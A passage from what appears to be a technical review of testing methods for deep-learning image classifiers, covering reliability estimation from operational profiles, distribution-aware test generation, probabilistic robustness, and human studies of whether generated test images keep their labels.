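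For the images, Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the method. They used a variational autoencoder to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They then tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported times per cell, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10. They gave no confidence limits for the resulting reliability estimates.

### Searching for likely failures

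Drawing tests exactly according to the profile finds faults slowly in a good network, because most of the tests pass. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents HDA, a method that uses the profile to choose seeds and then searches for a failure close to each one.

HDA compresses the images with an autoencoder and estimates how common each seed's features are. Measuring each seed's fragility directly would use up the testing budget, so HDA relies on one of two quick indicators, either how steeply the network's output changes at the seed or how close the seed's class scores are to those of any image from another class. In tests on five image collections, the average correlation of these indicators with measured fragility was between 0.56 and 0.79. HDA multiplies the indicator by its estimate of how common the seed's features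 are and keeps the seeds with the highest products.

Choosing seeds only for the network's uncertainty would work against this aim. Huang and colleagues tried DeepGini, which favours images whose class probabilities are evenly spread. On MNIST, its seeds had about half the average density of random ones, whereas HDA's had almost nine times as much.

The search around each seed begins with 1,000 noisy copies. In each round, it selects promising copies, exchanges parts between pairs of them and randomly alters some values, without leaving a small region around the seed. It chooses between two scores:

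$$F_1 = \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x') - f_y(x'), \qquad F_2 = F_1 + \alpha\, Q(x,x')$$

Here $f_i(x')$ is the probability the network assigns to class $i$, $y$ is the correct class, and $Q$ is higher when the altered image looks more like the seed. A positive $F_1$ means the network is wrong. While the network still classifies most copies correctly, the search uses $F_1$ alone. Once the network misclassifies most of them, the search switches to $F_2$ to make the changes less visible, and it switches back if too many copies stop causing failures. With only $F_2$, a high $\alpha$ could leave the search with images nearly identical to the seed and no failures.

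Huang and colleagues compared HDA with PGD, the step-by-step attack described earlier, and with a search guided by neuron coverage. The table shows the results when all three started from HDA's seeds.

| Measure | PGD | Coverage-guided | HDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: seeds with a failure | 78.5% | 3.0% | 67.6% |
| SVHN: seeds with a failure | 98.9% | 13.8% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10: seeds with a failure | 100% | 44.9% | 100% |
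| CIFAR-10: difference from the seeds (FID) | 98.6 | 90.5 | 65.8 |
| CIFAR-10: computing time | 10 s | 1,823 s | 709 s |

FID compares the features that an image network extracts from two sets of pictures, and a lower value means that the sets are more alike. PGD found at least as many failures as HDA and was about 70 times faster on CIFAR-10, but it needs access to the network's gradients, while HDA can work with class scores alone. HDA's images look more like their seeds, which isn't surprising because HDA is designed to keep changes small, while PGD only has to stay within the limit. An attack designed to find the smallest successful change would have been a fairer comparison.

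HDA's seeds also helped the other methods. On CIFAR-10, coverage-guided testing found failures for 15.0% of random seeds and 44.9% of HDA's seeds. In another comparison, on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, HDA found failures for 86.5% of seeds and PGD for 45.5%. But the reported densities indicate that PGD started from random seeds and HDA from its own, so the comparison doesn't show that HDA's search is better.

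### Is an invisible change a likely one?

HDA treats an altered image as more probable if it looks more like its seed. Small disturbances are more common than large ones, but a particular small pattern can still be extremely unlikely. Huang and colleagues measured how often random noise within the permitted region caused a failure. If their logarithms are natural, the typical rate for random CIFAR-10 seeds was about one in a million, yet PGD found a failure for every one of those seeds. The typical rate for HDA's seeds was about 8%, so failures around them are much more likely to arise by chance. That advantage comes from the choice of seeds, since the search still picks out the noise patterns that cause failures.

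Huang and colleagues also retrained networks on the failures that each method found. With 50,000 generated images from SVHN, the network retrained on HDA's failures correctly classified 91.3% of a new set of failures, compared with 70.1% for the network retrained on PGD's failures and 56.6% for the one retrained on the coverage-guided failures. However, they generated the new set with the same concern for image quality that guides HDA, which probably favoured HDA.

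The retraining also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images from about 94.9% to 80.6%. If a failure matters in proportion to its frequency, this is a serious loss. The original network got none of the new failures right, so the retrained one would give more correct answers overall only if such inputs made up more than about 13.5% of use. Retraining on just 500 generated images reduced ordinary accuracy by one percentage point and raised accuracy on the failures to 51.2%, so it would give more correct answers overall if such inputs made up more than about 2% of use.

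### Probabilistic robustness

Robust accuracy treats a seed with one failing neighbour the same as a seed with a million. *Probabilistic robustness* instead measures the share of a seed's neighbourhood that the network gets right:

$$\text{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta) = c(x)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is a random change drawn from a stated distribution. If 3 random changes in 1,000 cause a mistake, the seed scores 99.7%. A cell's failing share in the reliability model is one minus this quantity, when the changes follow the profile within the cell.

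A tester can also count the seeds for which the network handles at least a set share of changes correctly, such as 99%. This is stricter than averaging over all seeds and changes, but more lenient than allowing no failures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the aim as robustness to most changes rather than every one.

Researchers have designed training methods to improve probabilistic robustness. Some minimize the average loss under random changes, while others focus on the worst few per cent of those changes. Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods in *PRBench* and found that adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness more than the methods designed for it, with little or no extra effort. The specialized methods kept higher accuracy on unchanged images, and their results carried over better from training images to new ones.

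A newer method tries to combine the two approaches. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, start from a lower limit on probabilistic robustness. Their formula can be simplified. As the discussion of adversarial training showed, every mistake has a loss of at least $\log 2$. This gives

$$1 - \text{PR}(x) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\delta[L(x+\delta)]}{\log 2}$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. An average loss of 0.01 under random noise, for example, guarantees that no more than 1.4% of noise patterns cause a failure.

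The method trains on attacked images but gives each a weight proportional to $e^{-cL}$, where $L$ is the image's loss and the constant $c$ sets how strongly the method discounts extreme cases. With $c = 1$, three attacked versions of a photograph with losses of 1, 2 and 4 get weights of about 71%, 26% and 4%. Ordinary adversarial training would weight all three equally. Zhang and colleagues report that their method consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and that the same weighting can also improve it for networks trained with PGD.

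Probabilistic robustness estimates reliability only when both the seeds and the changes made to them reflect actual use. Uniform pixel noise, for example, doesn't represent the blur in a camera's images whenever a lorry passes.

### Labelling real inputs instead

If the system is already in service, or has a large store of recorded inputs, the tester may not need to generate new ones. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) selects which inputs a person should label from a large collection of unlabelled operational inputs. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but it wastes most of the labelling on inputs that an accurate network gets right.

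Their alternative is to pick doubtful inputs more often and correct for it afterwards. If an input has probability $\pi_i$ of being picked at each draw, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs in the collection, $n$ is the number of draws, and $z_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

As an invented example, suppose the network has low confidence on 100 of 1,000 recorded inputs. The tester makes 100 draws, half from those 100 inputs and half from the other 900. The network fails on 20 of the 50 low-confidence draws and 1 of the 50 others, so the raw failure rate is 21%. But each low-confidence input has a probability of 0.005 per draw, so its failure counts as 0.2, while a failure among the others counts as 1.8. The corrected rate is $(20 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 1.8)/100$, or 5.8%.

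Guerriero and colleagues tested eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers. The table gives the average number of failures found with 200 labels. The last three methods used the network's confidence to guide the selection.

| How the inputs were chosen | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| To resemble the whole collection | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
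| From groups with similar confidence | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| In proportion to the network's doubt | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| By moving towards clusters of doubtful inputs | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

The second method comes from Li, Ma and colleagues, who in 2019 were the first to use sampling to estimate a network's accuracy in operation. It starts with a few random inputs and adds others so that the network's internal activity on the sample resembles its activity on the whole collection. The method isn't designed to find extra failures, because a representative sample contains them at their normal rate.

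The method that found the most failures on MNIST gave some of the poorest estimates of accuracy. Sampling from groups was most often among the three most accurate methods, and sampling in proportion to doubt was a good compromise. Simple random sampling also estimated accuracy surprisingly well, especially with large samples. Unequal sampling can distort the estimate when the network is confident but wrong about an input. The tester is unlikely to pick such an input, so if one is picked, the correction gives it a very large weight and the estimate jumps.

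Real inputs contain realistic combinations of conditions, so the tester doesn't have to model how they arise. But people must label every selected input, and the collection can't include conditions that haven't occurred yet, such as next winter's weather. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. With 200 randomly selected inputs and a true failure rate of 7%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. Generated variants take less work to label if they keep their seeds' labels, and they can cover conditions for which nobody has data.

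### When the profile is wrong

Density is hard to estimate for images because they have many dimensions. If a tester splits the range of each of MNIST's 784 pixels into ten parts, there are $10^{784}$ cells, nearly all of them empty. Compressing the images helps, but the compressed code may not preserve information about the digit. Huang and colleagues compressed each SVHN house-number image to four values and grouped the codes into clusters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between clusters and digits was below 0.02, compared with about 0.57 on MNIST. An image can therefore look typical in the compressed space for reasons unrelated to its digit, such as the colour of the wall.

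Testing only the most probable cells also forces the tester to assume a failure rate for the rest. In the three-cell example, a tester might test A and B, which cover 99% of use, but not C. Assuming that every input in C fails gives a cautious overall estimate of 1.27%. Assuming that C fails at the average rate of the other two gives 0.27%, which misses the main source of failures. Zhao and colleagues allow either assumption.

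Profiles also change. If cell C's share of use rises from 1% to 5% and A's share falls by the same amount, the failure rate rises from 0.77% to 2.77%, although the network is the same. With the cell-based model, the tester can recalculate the rate by updating only the weights and keeping the measured failing shares. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the profile continuously from incoming data and watching for sudden changes. This can't help with conditions in cells nobody has tested.

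The weights also don't measure how harmful each failure is. Zhao and colleagues note that mistaking a red traffic light for a green one is dangerous, while the opposite mistake mainly affects performance. Their model can estimate the two rates separately, but someone still has to decide how many needless stops are as bad as one car driving through a red light.

Attackers are harder to account for because they choose inputs based on where the network fails. Zhao and colleagues exclude them from their paper on operational adversarial examples because an attacker's behavior is hard to predict from a distribution over inputs. If attacks that always succeed made up 1% of inputs in the three-cell example, the overall failure rate would rise from 0.77% to about 1.76%. To calculate this, the tester would need to know how often attacks will occur, and attackers may attack more often once they find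 a method that works.

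## Does a generated input keep its seed's label?

When testers count failures, they assume that each generated input keeps its seed's label. If the generator has turned a 5 into a clear 6, the tester records a correct output of "6" as a failure and an incorrect output of "5" as a pass.

| | Network gives the seed's label | Network gives another label |
|---|---|---|
| Image still deserves the seed's label | True pass | True failure |
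| Image deserves a different label | Hidden error | Often a false alarm |
| Nobody can label the image | No correct answer exists | No correct answer exists |

False alarms make up a larger share of the reported failures as networks improve. A search rewards any change that alters the network's answer, and a perfect network's answer would change only if the image showed something else or became unrecognizable. Riccio and Tonella report a sign of this from their 2020 work, in which failures generated for a good network were more likely to be invalid than those generated for a poor one.

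Realism is separate from both validity (whether a person can label the image at all) and label preservation. An image is realistic if it looks like something a camera or a pen might produce. A photograph of a dog recoloured bright purple is unrealistic, but it is valid and keeps its label. The neat 6 is valid and realistic but has lost its label. A photograph of a shoe is realistic but invalid for a digit classifier. A failure count needs valid images that keep their labels, and realism matters only when the tester wants to know how the network performs in ordinary use.

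### What people saw in the images

Riccio and Tonella had people judge failures from five generators: DeepXplore, DeepJanus, SINVAD, the feature-perturbation method of Dunn and colleagues, and DLFuzz, which adds faint noise that raises neuron coverage and pushes the network towards a mistake. Each generator produced 100 failures for MNIST digits and 100 for SVHN house numbers, all labelled 5. For ImageNet, each produced 20 failures labelled "pizza", except DeepJanus, which had no suitable way to draw one.

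The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each image to two of them. Each person chose a class or said that the image belonged to none.

| Generator | Digits: valid / kept label | House numbers: valid / kept label | Pizza: valid / kept label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
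| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |
| Feature perturbation | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| SINVAD | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |

The label-preservation rate is the share of valid images that keep their seed's label. Testers need it alongside the validity rate, because a high validity rate can hide changed labels. People accepted 90% of SINVAD's house-number images as valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original 5. One had become a convincing 1.

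The house-number results may understate how often the generators preserve a seed's label. DLFuzz makes only faint changes, so it is surprising that half of its valid images no longer looked like a 5. These images are 32 pixels wide and often include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may misread unaltered ones too. Riccio and Tonella don't report people's answers for the unaltered seeds, which would have settled this.

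The pizza results come from very few images. SINVAD's 83% is five images out of six. Feature perturbation scored perfectly on 20 images, which is compatible with a true rate of 86%, and pizza may be an unusually easy class to preserve. Dunn and colleagues' own judges had put label preservation at about 80%.

### Automated validators

Paying two people to check each image is slow, so some testers use a program to reject invalid images. Riccio and Tonella tried two such validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder trained on the same images as the network under test. The autoencoder usually reconstructs images like these better than unfamiliar ones, so the validator rejects an image if its reconstruction is too poor a match.

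The validators set the threshold for rejection differently. DAIV, introduced in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021), needs a second collection of images that are the same size but show something else, such as clothes when the task is digits. It picks the threshold that best separates the two collections. SelfOracle, designed to detect unfamiliar scenes for self-driving cars, fits a curve to the rebuilding errors on the training images alone. The tester then chooses what share of ordinary images SelfOracle may reject by mistake. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

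Averaged over the three tasks, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people on about 78%. A program that accepted every image would have agreed with people on about 88%, because they judged most of the images valid. Riccio and Tonella are therefore too generous in calling the validators' agreement with people a good match.

The separate counts are worse. The two people agreed with each other on 914 images and called 95 of them invalid. SelfOracle rejected 29 of those 95, along with 107 images that people considered valid. DAIV rejected 40 of the 95 and 216 valid ones. Several kinds of mistake contributed:

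- *Harmless noise.* MNIST digits have a perfectly black background, so faint specks look very unfamiliar to an autoencoder. DAIV accepted only 37% of DLFuzz's digits.
- *Blank images.* DeepXplore's brightness change turned some digits almost entirely white or black. Neither validator rejected any of the 19 digits that people called invalid, perhaps because a plain image is easy to rebuild.
- *An unfamiliar style.* DeepJanus drew house numbers as black-and-white outlines. SelfOracle accepted 1 of the 100, although people could read most of those they agreed on.
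- *Familiar pieces in a meaningless whole.* An autoencoder trained on ImageNet learns so many textures that it can rebuild almost anything. Both validators accepted every ImageNet image, including some from SINVAD in which people saw no real object.

These validators measure how much an image resembles the training data, not whether a person can label it. Neither checks the label, so the neat 6 would pass.

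### Invalid tests and coverage

Dola and colleagues applied their validator to tests for eight networks, four for digits and four for house numbers. The tests came from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that starts from one seed and computes which changes would activate a chosen neuron. The validator rejected 42% of the tests on average, and it rejected every test from DeepConcolic.

The 42% figure depends heavily on the validator. For DLFuzz's digits, the autoencoder rejected between 36% and 46% on three of the networks and under 1% on the fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with PixelCNN++, a model that calculates an image's probability pixel by pixel, it rejected all of them. In Riccio and Tonella's study, whenever people agreed on a DLFuzz digit, they called it valid. The two studies didn't use the same images, but results this different make it unsafe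 to read the 42% as the share of unrecognizable pictures.

The study also tested whether coverage measures distinguish accepted tests from rejected ones. In 72% of comparisons, the rejected tests reached at least as much coverage as the accepted ones. For one small digit network, 100 accepted DeepXplore tests activated 69% of the neurons, and adding 100 rejected tests raised this to 81%. An ordinary program usually handles invalid input in separate code, so invalid tests exercise only that code. A neural network has no such separation, and its neurons also respond to invalid input.

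DeepConcolic inflates the 72%, because it supplied a third of the comparisons and had no accepted tests to compare its rejected ones against. Without it, the rejected tests matched or beat the accepted ones in 38 of 64 comparisons, or 59%. This still supports the main point, since a useful measure of test quality should rarely favour rejected tests. The result is also a more basic objection to coverage than the weak correlations Harel-Canada and colleagues found, because a tool that aims for coverage can reach it with images nobody would want to test.

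### How much better are newer generators?

The generators in Riccio and Tonella's study date from 2021 or earlier. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs, GANs and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that makes images from text descriptions. The study used the same latent search for each, with 100 starting images per model and task, and 364 people judged the results. These are the counts for CIFAR-10.

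| Model and starting step | Misclassified | Judged valid | Also kept label | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, small | 32 | 17 | 5 | 16% |
| VAE, large | 39 | 12 | 4 | 10% |
| GAN, small | 46 | 21 | 4 | 9% |
| GAN, large | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| Diffusion, small | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| Diffusion, large | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |

The last column is the share of misclassified images that people confirmed as real failures. With $N$ reported failures, of which a share $v$ is valid and a share $k$ of those keeps its label, the confirmed number is

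$$N \times v \times k$$

For the diffusion model with small steps, this is $78 \times 0.603 \times 0.617$, or 29. People confirmed only 5 of the GAN's 69 misclassifications, although the GAN looks almost as productive as the diffusion model if all 69 are counted.

The diffusion model's advantage on CIFAR-10 is large, but smaller than the paper reports. With large steps, the diffusion model preserved 37 labels and the GAN preserved 5, a ratio of about seven. The paper gives the advantage as "up to 32×", but 32 is the difference between the two counts. The advantage also doesn't come only from the type of model, because Stable Diffusion had been trained on a huge collection of web images before the researchers adapted it to CIFAR-10, while the GAN had been trained only on CIFAR-10.

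The models ranked differently on simpler images. With large steps on MNIST, people confirmed 42 of the GAN's 96 misclassifications as failures, and 12 of the diffusion model's 87. On images of house numbers, no model produced more than 15 confirmed failures from its 100 starting images.

### When two people disagree

The 63% of images outside the 37% may not all be false alarms, because each image had two judges, and when they disagreed about whether it was valid, nobody knows which was right. Maryam and colleagues write that they excluded such images, but they calculated their percentages out of all misclassified images (47 of 78 gives their 60.26%), so a disagreement has the same effect as a verdict of "invalid".

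Riccio and Tonella left images the judges disagreed on out of the total, which can change a result a great deal. For SINVAD's house numbers, the judges agreed on 74 of 100 images and called 67 valid. That is 90% valid by Riccio and Tonella's method, but 67% if all 100 images are counted. For SINVAD's pizzas, including the disagreements would lower the share of valid images from 60% to 30%.

Leaving out images that two people disagree about tends to make a generator look better than it is, because those images are often unclear. Counting them all as invalid is too strict, since one of the two people may have been careless. A paper could report the number of disagreements so that readers can calculate the result either way.

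*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* used another method, in which two annotators discussed each disagreement until they settled on an answer. They were also asked a different question, "Is this image a valid example of this class?" The answer covers both validity and label preservation, which is enough for a failure count. But naming the class may encourage people to see it, so asking them to pick from a list, as the other two studies did, is a harder test.

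### Do larger steps lose more labels?

Maryam and colleagues tested two starting sizes for the random changes to the latent code, one ten times the other. They found no clear evidence that the larger size made the generated inputs less likely to be valid or to keep their seed's label, although one would expect larger changes to lose more labels.

Their combined counts for all models and tasks are slightly less favourable. People confirmed 271 of the 715 misclassifications produced with small steps (38%) and 363 of the 1,104 produced with large ones (33%). Larger steps therefore produced more confirmed failures, but people had to check more images to find each one. The results differed greatly between tasks. On house numbers, larger steps increased the diffusion model's misclassifications from 66 to 95 but reduced its confirmed failures from 15 to 4. On CIFAR-10, larger steps increased both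 misclassifications and confirmed failures.

The experiment was a weak test of step size because the search doubles its step whenever a round brings no improvement. After four such rounds in a row, a small step is 16 times its starting size, which is larger than the large step's starting size. Many of the "small-step" images may therefore have come from large steps.

### Labels can change within a pixel budget

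Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that an MNIST image's true label can change even when every pixel stays close to its original value. They looked for *invariance-based adversarial examples*, in which a small change alters the true label but not the network's answer. These are the hidden errors in the table at the start of this section.

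Their program made each one as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as a 3.
2. Slightly rotate and shift the training images of all other digits, and find the one that then lies closest to it.
3. Change the test digit towards that image as far as the budget allows.
4. Ask people what the result shows.

Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image chose the same new digit.

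| How the image was made | Budget | Label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0% |
| By program | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| By program | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

The unaltered images serve as a control, which the house numbers lacked. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100, so the alterations must have caused the new labels. Another version of the program, which limited the number of changed pixels instead, changed the label of 55% of images by altering about 26 of the 784 pixels.

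This result shows a gap in the evidence for the small-change assumption, because that evidence came from distances between images already collected. MNIST's digits are all centred and tidied, so few of them have the awkward shapes between a 3 and a 5, though people can still read those shapes when somebody draws them.

A correct mathematical certificate can still guarantee the seed's label for images that people would label differently. One network had a proof that at least 87% of its test images would keep their predicted label under any change within a budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues used a program to make 100 images at that budget. The network gave these images the seed's label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

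Adversarial training encourages a network to keep the seed's label even when the correct label has changed, because it penalizes every other answer throughout the permitted region. Among the images whose label had changed at 0.3, an ordinary network gave the same label as people for 33%, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks did so for none. High robust accuracy on MNIST may therefore partly reflect a network's failure to respond to real changes.

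### People's answers on attacked photographs

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a tenth of MNIST's 0.3, so label changes should be rarer. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how often labels change. They had trained the network that led the public ranking described earlier, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The attack had fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, then tried to classify those images.

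The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four judges gave it the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images (28%) were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had created a clear picture of something else, and most judges made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

If people would have classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and people's estimated accuracy to 96.46%. The invalid images therefore explain some of the network's errors, but most of its errors were on valid images, and its accuracy is still about 17 points below people's.

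The figure of 727 is a rough estimate. The judges were few and worked on the project. Their accuracy was 25% higher on the unaltered versions of these images, but they still made mistakes, so some of the images may have been unclear before the attack. The rule can also err in the other direction, by counting lucky guesses as evidence that an image is valid. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add their answers.

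The figure also applies to attacks on one very robust network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks mislead people more easily when the attacked network is robust. An attack on an ordinary network can succeed by adding what looks like faint static, while a robust network may change its answer only when the picture begins to look like something else. Invalid images therefore matter most for the networks at the top of a robustness ranking.

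### Ways to reduce the problem

Checking failures by hand is the most dependable remedy, and a tester who only needs a corrected count can check a sample. Suppose a generator reports 1,000 failures, and several people check 200 of them, picked at random, and confirm 74. The best estimate is 370 real failures, with a 95% range of about 310 to 430. Adding some unaltered seeds to the sample would show how often people misread the originals. The sample also needs some images that the network passed, because checking only the failures can't reveal hidden errors.

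Tighter budgets reduce label changes, but they also exclude most rotations and weather, and no single budget suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that solves this would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a program could classify any new image by finding the nearest of a few labelled examples, one per class.

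Limits on a latent search work differently, by keeping the search near codes that were well represented in the generator's training. Truncation, described earlier, is one such limit. Maryam and colleagues used another, keeping every number in a code within the range observed during training. Their preliminary experiments suggested that this was essential for validity, but most of their CIFAR-10 failures still remained unconfirmed.

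A validator can also guide the search instead of filtering its results. Dola and colleagues added their autoencoder's score to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favored misclassified images that the autoencoder scored as valid. The average time to find an accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the same autoencoder guided the search and judged the results, and no people checked them. A search guided by a validator may also favor invalid images that the validator wrongly accepts.

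Riccio and Tonella suggest training validators on images with faint noise, so that the validators stop rejecting images over harmless specks. They also suggest adding information about meaning, collected from people. These changes could improve judgements of validity. But a program that checks the label has to recognize what the image shows, so it is another classifier and makes errors too.

A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, is an obvious candidate for that job. In the only direct comparison among these studies, GPT-4 gave the original label for 44% of the 2,629 attacked photographs, while the three people averaged about 64%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current models. Newer models may do much better, but they are also neural networks, and attacks made for one network sometimes fool another. A tester could have such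 a model sort the images and have people check a random sample of its answers, including those where it agrees with the network under test.

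## Do the methods agree with one another and with performance in the field?

Even if every label is right, a test result can mislead a tester if another generator would produce a conflicting result, or if the result is only weakly related to how the network performs in service. Few studies compare tools, and fewer compare test results with performance in real conditions, but the existing comparisons show large disagreements.

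### Four tools on three image collections

Mzoughi and colleagues compared DeepHunter, AdvGAN and SINVAD, all described earlier, with a fourth tool called DeepFault. DeepFault borrows a technique for finding bugs in ordinary code, where a line that runs mostly in failing tests is a likely culprit. It applies the same reasoning to neurons. One of its three formulas, Tarantula, gives each neuron the suspicion score

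$$\frac{a_f/F}{a_f/F + a_p/P}$$

where the neuron was active on $a_f$ of the $F$ inputs that the network got wrong and on $a_p$ of the $P$ inputs that it got right. For example, a neuron that was active on 40 of 50 wrong inputs and 190 of 950 right ones scores $0.8/(0.8 + 0.2)$, or 0.8. DeepFault then changes images to increase the output of the most suspicious neurons, within a limit on the change to each pixel.

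The table shows the share of seeds for which each tool found at least one failure, followed by the perceptual distance between the new images and their seeds. LPIPS measures this distance by comparing the features that AlexNet extracts from two images. A lower value means that the features are more similar.

| Tool | MNIST: seeds broken / distance | CIFAR-10: seeds broken / distance | ImageNet: seeds broken / distance |
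|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 71.4% / 0.45 | 72.0% / 0.23 | 34.0% / 0.22 |
| DeepFault | 1.0% / 0.17 | 90.0% / 0.61 | 42.6% / 0.44 |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% / 0.12 | 83.8% / 0.29 | 32.0% / 0.30 |
| SINVAD | 89.0% / 0.29 | 52.3% / 0.56 | 100% / 0.94 |

A different tool caused failures on the most seed images in each dataset. DeepFault was last by a wide margin on MNIST's digits but first on CIFAR-10's photographs, so a developer who chose a tool from the MNIST results would have rejected the most effective one for CIFAR-10.

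SINVAD's 100% on ImageNet doesn't count because of the black and otherwise invalid images mentioned earlier. Mzoughi and colleagues couldn't adapt its variational autoencoder to the larger pictures. The problem seems to be mainly the autoencoder, not SINVAD's search method. When Riccio and Tonella ran SINVAD on ImageNet with BigGAN in place of the autoencoder, people accepted 60% of the images on which the two judges agreed.

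DeepFault's 1% may also be weak evidence about the tool itself. Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that its strategy suits collections with richer features, but they ran every tool at its default settings. On MNIST, DeepFault's average pixel change was 0.13 on their scale, compared with 2.50 to 9.41 for the other three tools. On CIFAR-10, it was 7.85. A larger step might have broken many more digits. They also used a different network for each collection (LeNet-5, VGG16 and EfficientNetB3), so the experiment can't separate the effects of the images and the network.

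Even the ranking by speed differed between datasets. On MNIST, DeepFault took 0.18 seconds per image and AdvGAN took 15.6, but on ImageNet DeepFault took 743 seconds and AdvGAN took only 60. DeepHunter was the slowest on ImageNet, at 18 minutes per image.

### Do more failures mean less natural images?

Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools which cause more failures tend to produce less natural images, because they have to change the seeds more aggressively. Their table doesn't support this as a general rule. AdvGAN caused failures with the most seeds on MNIST, yet its images stayed closest to the seeds, while SINVAD caused failures with the fewest seeds on CIFAR-10 and its images were almost the farthest from them.

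Across the four tools, the correlation between seeds broken and distance is 0.15 on MNIST and −0.10 on CIFAR-10. It is 0.98 on ImageNet, but SINVAD's invalid images account for much of that, and four points are too few to establish a trend. A trade-off is more plausible within a single tool, because raising the perturbation budget never reduces the number of failures an ideal search can find and usually makes the changes more visible. Testing this would require running each tool at several budgets, but this study used only one budget per tool.

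Another problem with using LPIPS to measure naturalness is that it measures closeness to the seed. If the seed is a photograph of a dog, a photograph of a different dog, or of the same dog after dark, is natural but far from the seed. An image with a faint pattern computed by an attacker can be very close to the seed even though no camera would produce it. DeepHunter can rotate a digit or change its brightness, which can move it far from the seed without making it look unnatural, while AdvGAN's training penalizes large changes. AdvGAN therefore has an advantage on LPIPS that is unrelated to realism.

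Which method's images are closer to their seeds also depends on the distance measure. On ImageNet, DeepHunter changed the pixels almost ten times as much as AdvGAN did (12.26 against 1.28), yet its images were closer to their seeds by LPIPS. Mzoughi and colleagues acknowledge that LPIPS is only a proxy and that other measures might contradict it.

### From random noise to nearby attacks

If networks that resist attack also resisted the effects of bad weather and poor cameras, testers could measure one kind of resistance and infer the other. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found a close connection between resistance to attack and resistance to one natural-looking change, random Gaussian noise, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

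Their argument starts with a linear classifier, for which a flat boundary separates correct answers from errors. If noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ causes errors at a rate $\mu$, the distance from seed $x_0$ to the nearest error is

$$d(x_0, E) = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $E$ is the set of errors and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the noise has $\sigma = 0.1$ and causes an error 1% of the time. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is much further away, at 5.54, because the noise changes all 3,072 values and $0.1\sqrt{3072} = 5.54$. So a network that handles 99% of large random changes can still have an error more than 20 times closer, in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

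Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction by searching for nearby errors with PGD. For most test images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the nearest error they found was about as far away as the formula predicted.

The formula also helps explain why the noise-trained network in *PRBench* withstood over 99% of random patterns but no attacks. In the linear case, even a large reduction in random errors would do little to hinder an attacker. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31, and cutting it to one in a million increases the distance to 0.48.

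A related theorem holds for every classifier, linear or not. If 1% of noisy copies cause errors at $\sigma = 0.1$, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A network with no errors near noisy images must therefore perform well on noisy images. Ford and colleagues used this connection as a quick check on defences. Several published defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers did not improve performance in Gaussian noise, so a simple noise test would have raised suspicion before anyone designed a stronger attack.

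### From attacks to fog and blur

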